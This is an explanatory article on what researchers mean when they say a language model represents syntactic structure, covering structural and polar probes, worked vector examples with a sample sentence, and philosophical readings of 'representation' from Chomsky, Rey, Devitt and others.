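# What it means to say that a large language model represents linguistic structure

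## What is claimed when a language model is said to represent grammatical structure?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its designers write no rules of grammar into it, yet such models now almost always produce grammatical sentences, and for most of a decade researchers have looked inside them to find out how. They often report that a model represents syntax, the parse tree of a sentence, or the subject of a verb. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 160 studies that looked for linguistic knowledge inside such models, and 113 of them concerned syntax.

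Researchers use "represent" for quite different relations between a network and a grammar, so the claim that a language model represents grammatical structure can be trivially true or plainly false, depending on which relation the writer means. They disagree little about what the models are, and only moderately about what a parse tree is.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".) From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token,

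P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and to write text it picks a likely one, appends it and runs again on the longer sequence. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how training works. The network makes the same prediction over and over on existing text. Each time, an algorithm compares the prediction with the word that really came next, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix what it computes) so that the error would shrink if the same context came up again.

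A language model first uses a look-up table to give each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. At this stage, "rust" gets the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention forms a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors for each token, with weights that depend on the text, and uses the mixture to update the token's own vector. After a few layers, the vector for "rust" depends heavily on the words around it. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there. A model with twelve layers computes seventy-two hidden states for a sentence of six tokens, and it predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state for the last token.

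Which tokens can contribute to a hidden state depends on the model's design. In a decoder, such as a GPT model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones to its left. An encoder, such as Google's BERT of 2018, uses the whole sentence, and BERT learns by filling in missing words, not by continuing a text. These differences limit how far the older evidence applies to what most people now call large language models, which are decoders. Of the 160 studies that López-Otal and colleagues reviewed, 122 included BERT or its single-language variants, and very few included decoders. The review stops in October 2024, and researchers have since examined much larger decoders in the same way.

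### One sentence and two trees

A *structural description* is the structure that a grammar assigns to a sentence. Two kinds dominate the work on language models, and a short sentence will do to show both:

*The keys to the cabinet rust.*

A *dependency tree* links each word to the word it depends on.

| Word | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | keys | determiner (det) |
| keys | rust | subject (nsubj) |
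| to | cabinet | case marker (case) |
| the | cabinet | determiner (det) |
| cabinet | keys | noun modifier (nmod) |
| rust | nothing | root of the tree |

The labels come from Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme for many languages, and *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) lists them. "To" attaches to "cabinet", and not the other way round, because of a rule in Universal Dependencies' *Syntax* that function words attach directly to the most closely related content word. Other grammars treat this relation differently.

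A *phrase-structure tree* groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, until a single node covers the sentence. In brackets:

[S [NP [NP The keys] [PP to [NP the cabinet]]] [VP rust]]

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase and VP for verb phrase. "The cabinet" is inside a prepositional phrase within the subject.

In both trees, the noun next to the verb is not its subject, which is what makes the sentence useful. In the string, "keys" stands four places before "rust" and "cabinet" only one, but in the dependency tree "keys" is one link away from the verb and "cabinet" is two. English verbs agree with their subjects (the keys *rust*, a cabinet *rusts*), so a program that matched the verb to the nearest noun would pick the wrong form. Millière explains that researchers call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor and put such nouns into test sentences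 for this reason. In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues tested an older type of network this way, comparing the probabilities it gave to the singular and the plural verb. The network that had learned only from next-word prediction did much worse than chance when four attractors came between the subject and the verb. BERT later handled the same test almost perfectly.

Such results concern the model's output. A model might prefer "rust" because some internal state keeps track of the subject, or because a set of cruder regularities happens to yield the right verb. The second explanation is plausible, since in one study that Millière discusses, GPT-2 wrongly matched pronouns such as "himself" to the closest noun phrase instead of a more distant subject. Saying that a model represents the structure therefore goes beyond saying that it gets the verb right, because it makes a claim about the model's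 hidden states.

A tree describes a whole sentence, whereas a hidden state belongs to one token at one layer and, in a decoder, cannot depend on later tokens. When a decoder computes its states for "keys", the verb has yet to come. Even at "rust" the structure is unsettled, because the word could still be part of a noun phrase about rust on a cabinet, with the real verb to follow. No single hidden state is the obvious place to look for the tree, so anyone who says that the model represents the tree needs to say which states do so, and at what point in the sentence.

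### Probes, vehicles and contents

Researchers usually look for such structure with a *probe*, a separate model trained to predict a linguistic label or tree from the language model's hidden states. The language model itself stays unchanged. For the example, a researcher would collect hidden states from many sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, train a small classifier on this data, and then test whether it labels the subject of "The keys to the cabinet rust" as plural. Recovering a whole tree requires an additional technique. Information is *decodable* if some probe can recover it from the hidden states. Well over a hundred of the studies reviewed by López-Otal and colleagues used probes.

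In philosophy, Egan's *How to think about mental content* distinguishes a representational *vehicle*, a physical state that produces behaviour, from its *content*, which is what the state represents. In a language model, the candidate vehicles are hidden states or patterns across several of them, and the candidate contents are claims such as "the subject is plural" or "'keys' depends on 'rust'".

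A state that has content can misrepresent. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, lists among the constraints philosophers widely accept that a theory of representation must allow for misrepresentation, as when someone believes that a white wall is red. A hidden state with the content "'cabinet' is the subject" would misrepresent the example sentence, whereas a hidden state that merely correlates with the subject's number cannot misrepresent that number.

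### Two current uses of one verb

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, studied which words people stress when they read aloud. They took their labels from audiobook recordings and trained linear probes, which can only weight and add up the numbers in a hidden state, on fifteen text models. They use "represented" to mean that a linear classifier, given labelled training data, can recover the information from the hidden states. This does not imply that the model has a concept of emphasis or can use one while it generates text. The same definition applies to syntax, where a model represents "keys" as the subject of a sentence if a linear probe can recover this from its hidden states. This weak definition suits their purpose, since they want to show that the hidden states contain more information than the models' answers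 to direct questions do.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) mean more by "represent". In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to critics of their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, they state that language models do represent hierarchical structure. They cite behavioural tests, but treat probing combined with *interventions* as more important evidence. Interventions are experiments that change a hidden state while the model runs to see how its output changes. They argue that these experiments begin to explain why the model outputs what it does. They also grant that the parses inside the models can be wrong.

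Neither of those last two remarks fits the thinner definition, which deliberately leaves open whether the model's output depends on the information. Under that definition, when a probe returns a wrong tree, we can conclude only that this probe could not recover the right one, not that the model misparsed the sentence.

Suppose a linear probe recovers "keys" as the subject of the example. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could then describe the subject as "represented". Someone who wants the kind of support that Futrell and Mahowald point to would also need to alter the hidden state so that the probe outputs "singular", changing as little else as possible, and test whether the model's preference shifts from "rust" to "rusts".

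Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, observe that machine learning researchers often use "representation" loosely, for any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers, while philosophers and cognitive scientists typically demand something more substantial. Both usages are legitimate as long as everyone knows which one is meant. In practice, a result obtained under the loose usage can easily end up in a debate that assumes the stricter one.

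### Trivially true, trivially false

In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl argues that the claim that language models have linguistic representations is trivially true on some readings of "linguistic representation" and trivially false on others. An intermediate reading that would make the claim informative is, on this view, harder to find than one would expect.

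A claim about a trained model is *trivially true* if it would have been true whatever researchers had found out about that model, because almost any system would meet its standard. It is *trivially false* if it would have been false whatever they had found out, because no system of that kind could meet its standard. A *liberal reading* of "represents" sets so low a standard that the claim is trivially true, and a *strict reading* sets so high a standard that it is trivially false. A reading can be trivial without being obviously so, and it may take a theorem to show that it is. Philosophers of mind have the same worry about representation in general. Martínez reports broad agreement that a theory should be neither too permissive nor too restrictive about what counts as a representation. On this view, river pebbles clearly don't count, some activity in the visual system probably does, and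 many cases in between are disputed.

Two checks help to catch a trivial reading of the claim. One, which catches readings that are too liberal, is to ask whether an untrained network would pass the same test. A network with the same architecture but random weights has learned nothing from text, so whatever the test detects in it did not come from learning a language. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) includes a baseline of this sort, a copy of BERT with random transformer weights. The copy keeps BERT's own input vectors, so some of its score may reflect what BERT had learned about single words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use a baseline with no language model at all, a classifier that takes a random vector for each word.

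The random copy usually succeeds to some degree but does worse than the trained model, so the size of the gap matters. A reading of the claim can pass this check and still be uninformative. If every network satisfies it after training on any text, even shuffled text, we learn nothing about grammar from the claim.

A reading of "represents" is too strict if any system built on vectors would fail it. For example, requiring discrete symbols laid out in the form of a tree may rule out lists of numbers from the start, however good the model. Showing that a reading is too strict in this way takes an argument about vectors in general, since no one can test every possible vector system. Showing that it isn't is easier, because one vector-based system that would pass is enough, even one built by hand. The suspicion that neural networks are the wrong kind of thing to represent structure is old. Millière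 and Buckner recall the dilemma that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn posed in 1988, on which neural networks either fail to capture the systematic character of language and thought or merely implement a symbolic architecture.

A conclusion about a language model can be useful even if it holds before training. As Millière and Buckner point out, the architecture, learning objective and training data can settle some questions in advance; complexity theory, for instance, yields proofs about what transformers cannot compute. But those results concern a design, while someone who cites experiments on BERT to show that it represents syntax presents the claim as a discovery about BERT. If any outcome of the experiments would have led to the same conclusion, they provide no evidence for it.

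What linguists can learn from language models depends on what this claim means. Futrell and Mahowald treat the models as model systems, which show how linguistic structure can be learned and represented in something unlike what linguists had assumed. This suggests hypotheses about the brain, but only if the structure comes from training. If a network with random weights gives the same result, the result is not evidence about learning. An argument that would deny linguistic structure to every vector system doesn't show that a particular model failed to learn it.

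Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, have a more practical stake. López-Otal and colleagues mention hard-to-locate biases and false facts that models absorb from their training text, the adaptation of models to languages with small text collections, and faults in machine translation. Work on most of these requires knowing which internal state is responsible for which behaviour. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "rusts". The natural diagnosis is that it took "cabinet" for the subject. A liberal reading of "represent" does not support this diagnosis, because a probe may find "plural" in the hidden states while the model still produces a singular verb, and the reading does not connect the two. On a strict reading, the model never represented a subject at all, so it could not have picked the wrong one. Repairing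 the error requires a sense of "represent" on which the diagnosis could be wrong and an experiment could show it.

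## How is a syntactic tree read off a model's hidden states?

Looking for a dependency tree in a model's hidden states requires a definition of what counts as finding one. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) treats the tree as present in the vectors if the distances between the words' vectors match the distances between the words in the tree. Much of the later work starts from this definition.

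The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path joining them. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", for example, "to" is at distance 3 from "rust". These distances determine the whole tree except for the direction of its links, because two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is 1.

Hewitt and Manning hypothesized that some linear transformation, the same for every sentence, makes the distances between hidden states match the distances in the tree. They did not expect the raw distances to match, because hidden states also have to carry a word's meaning and whatever else helps to predict text.

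### Fitting the matrix

Write hᵢ for the hidden state of the i-th word at some chosen layer. (Where the model splits a word into several tokens, Hewitt and Manning average the tokens' hidden states.) The probe is a single matrix B. It turns each hidden state into a new vector Bhᵢ, and the predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference between their new vectors:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

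At the start the entries of B are arbitrary and the predictions are useless. The training data are sentences for which human annotators have supplied the trees. For a sentence of n words, with d(i, j) for the path length between words i and j in the annotated tree, the error is

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

which is the average mismatch over all pairs of words. Gradient descent then adjusts B, a little at a time, to shrink this error across the training sentences.

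Predicted distances are rarely whole numbers, so we can't just link the pairs of words at distance 1. Hewitt and Manning instead compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to link the two closest words, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop.

Researchers score the result in two ways. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of links in the annotated tree that also appear in the recovered one. The other score is Spearman's rank correlation. For a given word, it compares the order of the other words by true distance with their order by predicted distance. It includes distant pairs, which UUAS ignores.

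To find the direction of the links, researchers train a second matrix. After it transforms a word's vector, the vector's squared length should equal the word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other.

### The example in numbers

It is easy to build by hand a set of vectors that would satisfy this probe perfectly. Put "rust", the root of the tree, at the origin. Give each of the five links in the tree its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and let every link be one unit long. A word's position is then the sum of the links on the way to it from "rust". Taking the links in the order rust–keys, keys–The, keys–cabinet, cabinet–to, cabinet–the:

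| Word | Position | Squared distance from "rust" | Places from "rust" in the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 5 |
| keys | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| to | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| the | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| cabinet | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| rust | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the space, "keys" is closer to the verb than "cabinet" is, even though "cabinet" is next to the verb in the sentence. The squared distances between the other pairs also match the number of links between them in the tree. For example, "The" and "cabinet" differ by (0, 1, −1, 0, 0), whose squared length is 2, and the path between them, through "keys", has two links. The root, "rust", is at the origin, so each word's squared distance from it is also its depth in the tree.

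Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary distances in practice and left the reason open, but geometry explains part of it. "Keys" has three neighbours in the tree ("rust", "The" and "cabinet"), each at distance 1 from it and at distance 2 from one another. With ordinary distances, any two of these neighbours would have to lie on opposite sides of "keys" on a straight line, which is impossible for all three pairs at once. So ordinary distance cannot reproduce any tree in which a word has three neighbours, whereas squared distance can reproduce every tree, given enough dimensions.

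Suppose a fitted matrix slightly misplaces one word, putting "rust" at (0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0), shifted towards "cabinet". Its squared distance to "keys" becomes 1.36 and to "cabinet" 1.16. The error for the sentence is only 0.18, but the spanning tree now links "rust" to "cabinet" instead of "keys". Four of the tree's five links are right, so the attachment score is 80%, though the wrong link is the one that agreement depends on. The rank correlation for "rust" with the other five words falls from 1 to about 0.38.

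The hand-built positions show that a tree fits into a vector space, but they show nothing about any language model. Neither would a real matrix fitted to this one sentence. Six hidden states with hundreds of entries each are normally linearly independent, so for any six positions there is a matrix that maps the states to them. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis is not trivial because a single matrix B has to work for thousands of sentences, including sentences it was not trained on.

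### ELMo and BERT in 2019

Hewitt and Manning fitted probes to each layer of ELMo, a model of 2018 built from recurrent networks, and of two sizes of BERT. Their text came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed corpus, with trees in the Stanford Dependencies format, which is older than Universal Dependencies and differs from it in places. These are some of their figures for test sentences:

| Source of the distances | Links recovered (UUAS) | Rank correlation of distances |
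|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Those vectors, averaged with their neighbours' | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Those vectors, through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The top row links each word to the next and needs no model. This left-to-right chain gets almost half the links right because many English words depend on a neighbour. On the running sentence it gets two of five, The–keys and the–cabinet. The fourth row uses an untrained layer with random weights, the same size as ELMo's trained one. The trees recovered from it are mostly the left-to-right chain with simple deviations. The 17-point gap between this layer and ELMo's first layer is the table's best measure of what training on text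 contributed.

The fitted matrices could also be small. BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024 entries, but letting B produce vectors of more than 64 or 128 entries did not improve the results. Fitting a sentence of n words exactly takes n − 1 dimensions, so 128 is enough for almost any sentence. Hewitt and Manning took this as a sign that syntax occupies a small part of the space. They conceded that a deep neural network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better, but they meant their probe to test one strict hypothesis about the geometry.

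The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which accompanied the paper, applies the probe to the agreement problem. In four example sentences, the subject and verb stayed close in the probe's trees for BERT-large as more plural nouns came between them. The trees were otherwise faulty, and sometimes attached "the" to a verb, an error no ordinary parser would make.

### Which relation, and in which direction

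The structural probe's distances are the same in both directions and have no labels, so they don't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposes that angles encode the missing information. The difference hᵢ − hⱼ between the hidden states of two linked words has a direction as well as a length. The polar probe fits a matrix B under which differences for the same relation point the same way and differences for different relations are at right angles.

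They do this by adding a second term to the structural probe's error. For every pair of links s and s′ in the training data, it is

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − 1)² if the two links have the same label, and cos(Bs, Bs′)² if they do not,

averaged over all pairs and weighted by 10. After training they average the arrows for each relation into a prototype, one for subjects, one for determiners and so on. A new link gets the label of the prototype with which its arrow has the largest cosine, ignoring the sign. The sign then gives the direction, that is, which of the two words is the head.

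The polar probe cannot fit both the distances and the angles exactly. The running sentence has two determiner links, The–keys and the–cabinet. If their arrows are identical, "The" and "the" are exactly as far apart as "keys" and "cabinet", at a squared distance of 1, but in the tree they are three links apart. To fit the distances exactly, the matrix would have to keep the two determiner arrows at right angles, which the angle term penalizes. Any sentence that uses one relation twice has this problem, so the probe is always a compromise between the two terms.

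Despite this compromise, the polar probe recovered undirected links about as well as the structural probe when Diego-Simón and colleagues trained it on the English Web Treebank, 16,622 hand-annotated sentences from sources such as blogs, emails and reviews. They also measured how reliably two links of the same type point in more similar directions than two links of different types, where guessing would score 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, compared with 74% for the structural probe's space and 80% for the raw hidden states. The raw hidden states probably score high because nouns cluster together and so do verbs, which means the direction from a noun to a verb already gives some information about the relation. A polar probe fitted to a language model with random weights scored 50%.

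On layer 16, the probe got the words, direction and label all right for 70.2% of links with BERT-large, 62.9% with Llama-2 and 60.6% with Mistral. The last two are decoders with seven billion parameters. The probe may do better on BERT because BERT's states draw on the whole sentence, whereas a decoder's state for "keys" can't reflect the later word "rust", although the models differ in other ways too.

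### How well the probes hold up

Averages over a treebank hide which links a probe gets wrong. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the same two probes on 80,000 constructed sentences with known trees. Both probes did much worse when the linked words were farther apart in the sentence. Putting three adverbs and conjunctions between a subject and its verb, with no competing noun, lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes also did worse on links deep in the tree, and at depth 10 they did no better than the raw hidden states. The predictability of the words made hardly any difference, which is evidence against the idea that the probes merely pick up familiar word pairs.

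One of their examples, "The keys to the cabinet are big," is nearly the running sentence. On sentences like this one, with a single prepositional phrase, the polar probe tended to connect the verb to both nouns and miss the link between the preposition and its noun, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. The error was more common when the two nouns agreed in number ("The keys to the cabinets"). It was less common with BERT but still occurred. So the 2019 examples in which subject and verb stayed close were probably more favorable than typical results.

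Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which would bias any matrix fitted to them. The model may encode the tree in a curved way that no matrix can flatten, or may fail to encode it correctly. The probe's output does not distinguish between these explanations.

*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes an extension of the method to multilingual BERT, in which a single matrix recovered tree distances in every language tested. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) relaxes the restriction to linear maps. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) fitted structural probes to each layer of a wider set of models and found that, for most of them, the best layer was in the first half of the network.

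Recent models have been probed more widely for properties simpler than trees. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT-base to the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, in six languages for a word's inflection (that "keys" is plural, say) and its lexical identity (that it is a form of "key"). A linear probe could recover inflection at every layer. Lexical identity was easy to recover in the early layers but became increasingly hard to recover in later ones. In some models, the middle layers compress the hidden states into few dimensions. Probes stayed accurate in those layers, but steering the model by changing its hidden states worked less well.

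*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), the widest survey of the field, covers 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, selected from 636 candidates and published up to July 2025. The articles report 1,015 results in total. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%, while 69% of the articles deal only with English. The number of probing studies on encoders fell from 24 in 2022 to 9 in 2023, and studies of decoders almost never rely on probing alone. The evidence about syntax in hidden states therefore still comes largely from BERT and English text.

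Graichen and colleagues wanted to summarize the findings of all these studies, but the studies differed too much in concepts and methods, so they summarized only the results on one benchmark, BLiMP. It pairs each grammatical sentence with a minimally different ungrammatical one, and the score is how often a model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. The average across 25 papers was 72%, where chance is 50%. In papers that reported scores by phenomenon, the median was above 85% for agreement and below 75% for most phenomena that involve both syntax and semantics, including binding (which noun "himself" can refer to), quantifiers, and words like "ever" that need a negation or something similar nearby. Ellipsis was an exception, perhaps because BLiMP covers only special cases of it.

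This contrast rests entirely on output probabilities, with no probe involved, so it leaves open what the hidden states contain.

### What a good score establishes

Hewitt and Manning found a matrix that, when applied to the hidden states of layer 15 of BERT-large, gives distances between words from which a spanning tree can be built. In sentences not used to fit the matrix, the tree recovered 82.5% of the links marked by annotators. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that this is far from showing whether the model has learned syntax. A probe can show only whether the model encodes the phenomenon "in a manner extractable by my probe".

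The model produces the vectors, annotators produce the trees using one of several schemes, and the researcher trains the function that maps vectors to trees. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) notes that such a probe differs from an ordinary dependency parser mainly in the researcher's purpose. A parser trained on hidden states also learns a function from vectors to trees, but nobody takes its accuracy to show that the vectors already contained the trees. Researchers draw that conclusion from probes because they keep the function simple, though how far simplicity justifies the conclusion is disputed. The probe's matrix is not part of the language model, which produced the same hidden states and made the same choice between "rust" and "rusts" before anyone fitted the matrix.

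## What can "representing" a grammatical structure mean?

What we can learn about BERT from a fitted matrix depends on what it means for BERT to represent a tree, and researchers' wording often leaves this open. Diego-Simón and colleagues, for instance, use "represent" and "representation" in three ways. They recall that linguists originally formalized syntactic trees with "symbolic representations", where a representation is a piece of notation. They propose that a model's activations may represent the trees as well. And they note that the structural probe's distances "can represent the existence but not the type and direction" of syntactic relations, where a single number represents a fact about two words. The ambiguity doesn't affect their results, but anyone who wants to restate the results as a fact about the model has to choose which sense they mean.

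In *The ambiguity of BERTology*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Buder-Gröndahl distinguishes six readings of "linguistic representation" and concludes that none of them applies to language models in a straightforward way. ("BERTology" is a nickname for research on the inner workings of BERT and related models.) Three of the readings follow a common approach in philosophy, which usually distinguishes representations by their content. The other three come from a mentalist tradition in linguistics, associated above all with Noam Chomsky, which treats structural descriptions as properties of the vehicle itself, meaning the thing that does the representing.

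### Being about a tree and being shaped like one

Take a reader who has understood "The keys to the cabinet rust". On a content view, the reader is in some state that is about the sentence, and its content is, among other things, that "keys" is the subject. It doesn't matter what the state itself looks like. One could record the whole dependency tree by numbering the words from 1 to 6 and writing down, for each word, the number of the word it depends on, with 0 for the root:

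2, 6, 5, 5, 2, 0

Nothing in this list branches, yet anyone who knows the convention can redraw the tree from it.

On a vehicle view, the tree describes the reader's state. The state has parts that stand in certain relations, and the linguist's tree shows those relations at a high level of abstraction. It can do this without specifying what the state is about.

Neither view implies the other. The list of numbers has the right content without the right shape. Conversely, a six-person firm could have the right shape without the right content. Suppose its head has one direct report, who supervises an assistant and a manager, and the manager has two assistants. The firm's organization chart has exactly the shape of the dependency tree, but nobody would say that the firm represents the sentence.

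The two views also treat mistakes differently. A reader might at first take "cabinet rust" as a compound noun, meaning rust that forms on cabinets, and wait for a verb that never comes. On the content view, the reader has misrepresented the sentence. On the vehicle view, the reader's mind built one structure and then another, and neither structure can be false, just as a crystal can't be. One can still call the first parse a mistake, but only by comparing it with something else, such as what the writer meant.

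This is why the two families clash in a sentence like "BERT represents syntactic trees". For a linguist in the mentalist tradition, the tree *is* the speaker's representation. In the sentence about BERT, the tree is instead what some hidden states represent. The term "syntactic trees" comes from linguistics, which mostly does without content, whereas "represents", as philosophers use it, requires content.

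### Chomsky and Collins on representations of nothing

For Chomsky, a grammar is a theory of an I-language, his term for a state of an individual speaker's mind or brain. The properties it describes are what philosophers call narrow, meaning that they depend only on what is inside the speaker. In *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000), he compares this with vision. People who watch a series of images on a screen can see a cube turning in space, although there is no cube. A theory of vision explains which internal representation the visual system constructs from a given pattern of stimulation. The explanation is the same whether the pattern came from a real cube, a film of one or an experimenter's apparatus, so Chomsky sees no serious question about what the representation is "really" of.

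Chomsky understands linguistics in the same way. A phonetic representation is an internal structure that the systems for speaking and hearing can use, and one can study how it is built and what those systems do with it. This usage of "representation" is non-relational, meaning that the structure doesn't have to match anything external. Similarly, we can count the pictures in "she owns three portraits" without asking who sat for them, although for Chomsky there may be nothing that the structure represents.

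John Collins, a philosopher of language, defends this usage by considering what linguistic explanations require. English speakers reject "John's mother admires himself". A syntactic theory explains this with a principle about where the antecedent of "himself" may occur and a structure in which "John" is embedded in the subject phrase. If we add that the speaker's state not only has this structure but also has it as its content, we predict no further judgements about any sentence. Collins therefore regards talk of what linguistic states are about as an informal gloss on the theory, and he thinks philosophers who take it literally are looking for an object the theory doesn't need.

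People who defend the non-relational usage need not extend it to the rest of the mind. They can accept that a thought about Zeus is about Zeus, however philosophers explain that, and still hold that a syntactic structure is an abstraction from physiological properties that linguists suppose the brain to have. Nobody can yet identify those properties by examining a brain, so linguists use the tree in place of a description that neuroscience has not yet supplied.

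Language models are different because researchers have every weight and every hidden state. If someone says that a tree is an abstraction from BERT's mechanism, researchers can already ask which properties of the mechanism it abstracts from. In this respect, the non-relational usage is more open to challenge than the relational one, even though it looks more modest.

### Rey and Devitt on what the content would be

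Georges Rey accepts much of Chomsky's linguistics but rejects his account of representation. In *Representation of Language* (2020), he argues that noun phrases are not in the sound of speech, which has no gaps between most words and marks phrase boundaries even less reliably. No one expects to find them in the brain through surgery either. Rey concludes that noun phrases are "intentional inexistents", meaning that speakers have representations of them although there are none, as people have representations of unicorns. On this view, linguistics cannot do without content, because noun phrases occur only in the content of speakers' representations.

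Rey's argument about speech applies only partly to a language model, whose input is text. Spaces mark most word boundaries, even if the model's tokens do not always match words. But phrases and dependency links are no more visible in text than they are audible in speech. On Rey's view, a model that represented "the keys to the cabinet" as a noun phrase would be representing something that its input does not contain.

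In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), Michael Devitt argues that linguistics is about the sentences people utter and write. These sentences really have syntactic structure, because of how people use them and not just because of their sound or shape. He distinguishes a theory of those sentences from a theory of the speaker's competence. He gives the example of the dance a honeybee uses to indicate where food is. Biologists can state the rules that connect the dance with the location, but it does not follow that the bee represents these rules. Its competence only has to *respect* them, that is, produce dances that conform to them.

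Devitt finds no good evidence that human speakers represent the rules of their language, and he takes seriously the possibility that people process sentences without representing their syntactic properties. In his terms, a model that reliably chooses the correct verb form respects the English agreement rule, whether or not it represents that rule or the sentence's subject.

Rey and Devitt disagree about whether noun phrases exist, but they agree that representing one takes a state with a noun phrase in its content. Chomsky and Collins deny that linguistics needs any such state.

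The dispute between Rey and his opponents makes it seem doubtful that linguistic content is the easy case for language models, since one can at least point to a cabinet, unlike a grammatical structure. Philosophers who write about these models nonetheless tend to treat it as the easy case. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), for example, describes the key question as whether models can represent entities in the world or only "shallow" linguistic contents that do not reach outside language.

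### Six readings and their verdicts

The table divides each family into three, according to what a model would need to represent a grammatical structure. The division follows the positions just described, so its names and verdicts differ from those in Buder-Gröndahl's article.

| Reading | What the model needs | Verdict on language models | Is the verdict trivial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content:* tracking | States that vary with the structure of the sentence, so that someone could recover it | True | Yes, if any method of recovery counts |
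| *Content:* structure in the sentence (Devitt) | States whose content is a structure that the sentence really has | Undecided without a theory of what gives a model's states content | No |
| *Content:* structure in content alone (Rey) | States whose content is a noun phrase or a link, although there are none | Undecided, and harder to decide, since no object helps to fix the content | No |
| *Vehicle:* written-out tree | Separate symbols inside the model, arranged as a tree | False | Yes, if no system of vectors can contain such symbols |
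| *Vehicle:* tree under a mapping | States that some function turns into the tree | True | Yes, if any function counts |
| *Vehicle:* abstraction from the mechanism (Chomsky, Collins) | A mechanism for processing sentences that the tree describes abstractly | False if only the human language faculty counts; otherwise undecided | Yes if only the human faculty counts; otherwise no |

A single experiment can support both the tracking reading and the mapping reading. Under the tracking reading, the tree belongs to the sentence, and the hidden states carry information about it. Under the mapping reading, the tree is the arrangement of the hidden states, seen through a suitable function. The distinction matters when the tree is wrong for the sentence, because it may then be either misinformation about the sentence or an accurate picture of how the states are arranged.

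The last row needs two verdicts because Chomsky's theory is about a human faculty. If "syntactic structure" just means a property of that faculty, then by definition no language model has any. Some linguists may be content with this. But then "BERT has no syntactic structure" follows from how they use the term, and would be true even if BERT had a mechanism that worked exactly like the human one.

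Futrell and Mahowald explicitly reject such a narrow standard. They would not deny that a model has linguistic structure just because its representations don't exactly match one theory of syntax, or because it doesn't parse every sentence as a human would. They claim that models represent the *kinds* of structures that linguists posit, embedded in a continuous vector geometry. "Embedded" suggests the vehicle family, with the tree as an arrangement of vectors. Their concession that a model's parses can be wrong fits the content family better. "Kinds" needs a lower limit, because a left-to-right chain, in which each word depends on the next, is also formally a dependency tree.

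### One probe, six conclusions

Buder-Gröndahl uses the structural probe as his test case. It is a good one because it gives a precise result, a score of 82.5% for BERT-large, that stays the same however we interpret it.

On the tracking reading, this evidence is nearly as direct as possible. The hidden states vary with the annotated structure closely enough for a matrix to recover most of it. The states of an untrained recurrent layer also vary with the structure, though less closely, so a writer who adopts this reading can't treat the claim that a model "represents" the structure as, by itself, a discovery about training.

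If the claim is about a tree under a mapping, the same number describes the geometry of BERT's states. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was of this type, since it concerned distances between vectors and did not require the vectors to be about anything.

The case for a written-out tree is weaker. Layer 15 of BERT-large contains no nodes or links, and a discrete tree appears only when the researcher's program builds one outside the model. This would be true even if the score were 100%, so the verdict is trivial.

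The probe does not show whether the tree is an abstraction from BERT's mechanism. The tree is such an abstraction only if BERT's later computations depend on "keys" being closer to "rust" than "cabinet" is in the space that the matrix defines. The later layers might use this geometry, or they might use something else that is correlated with it.

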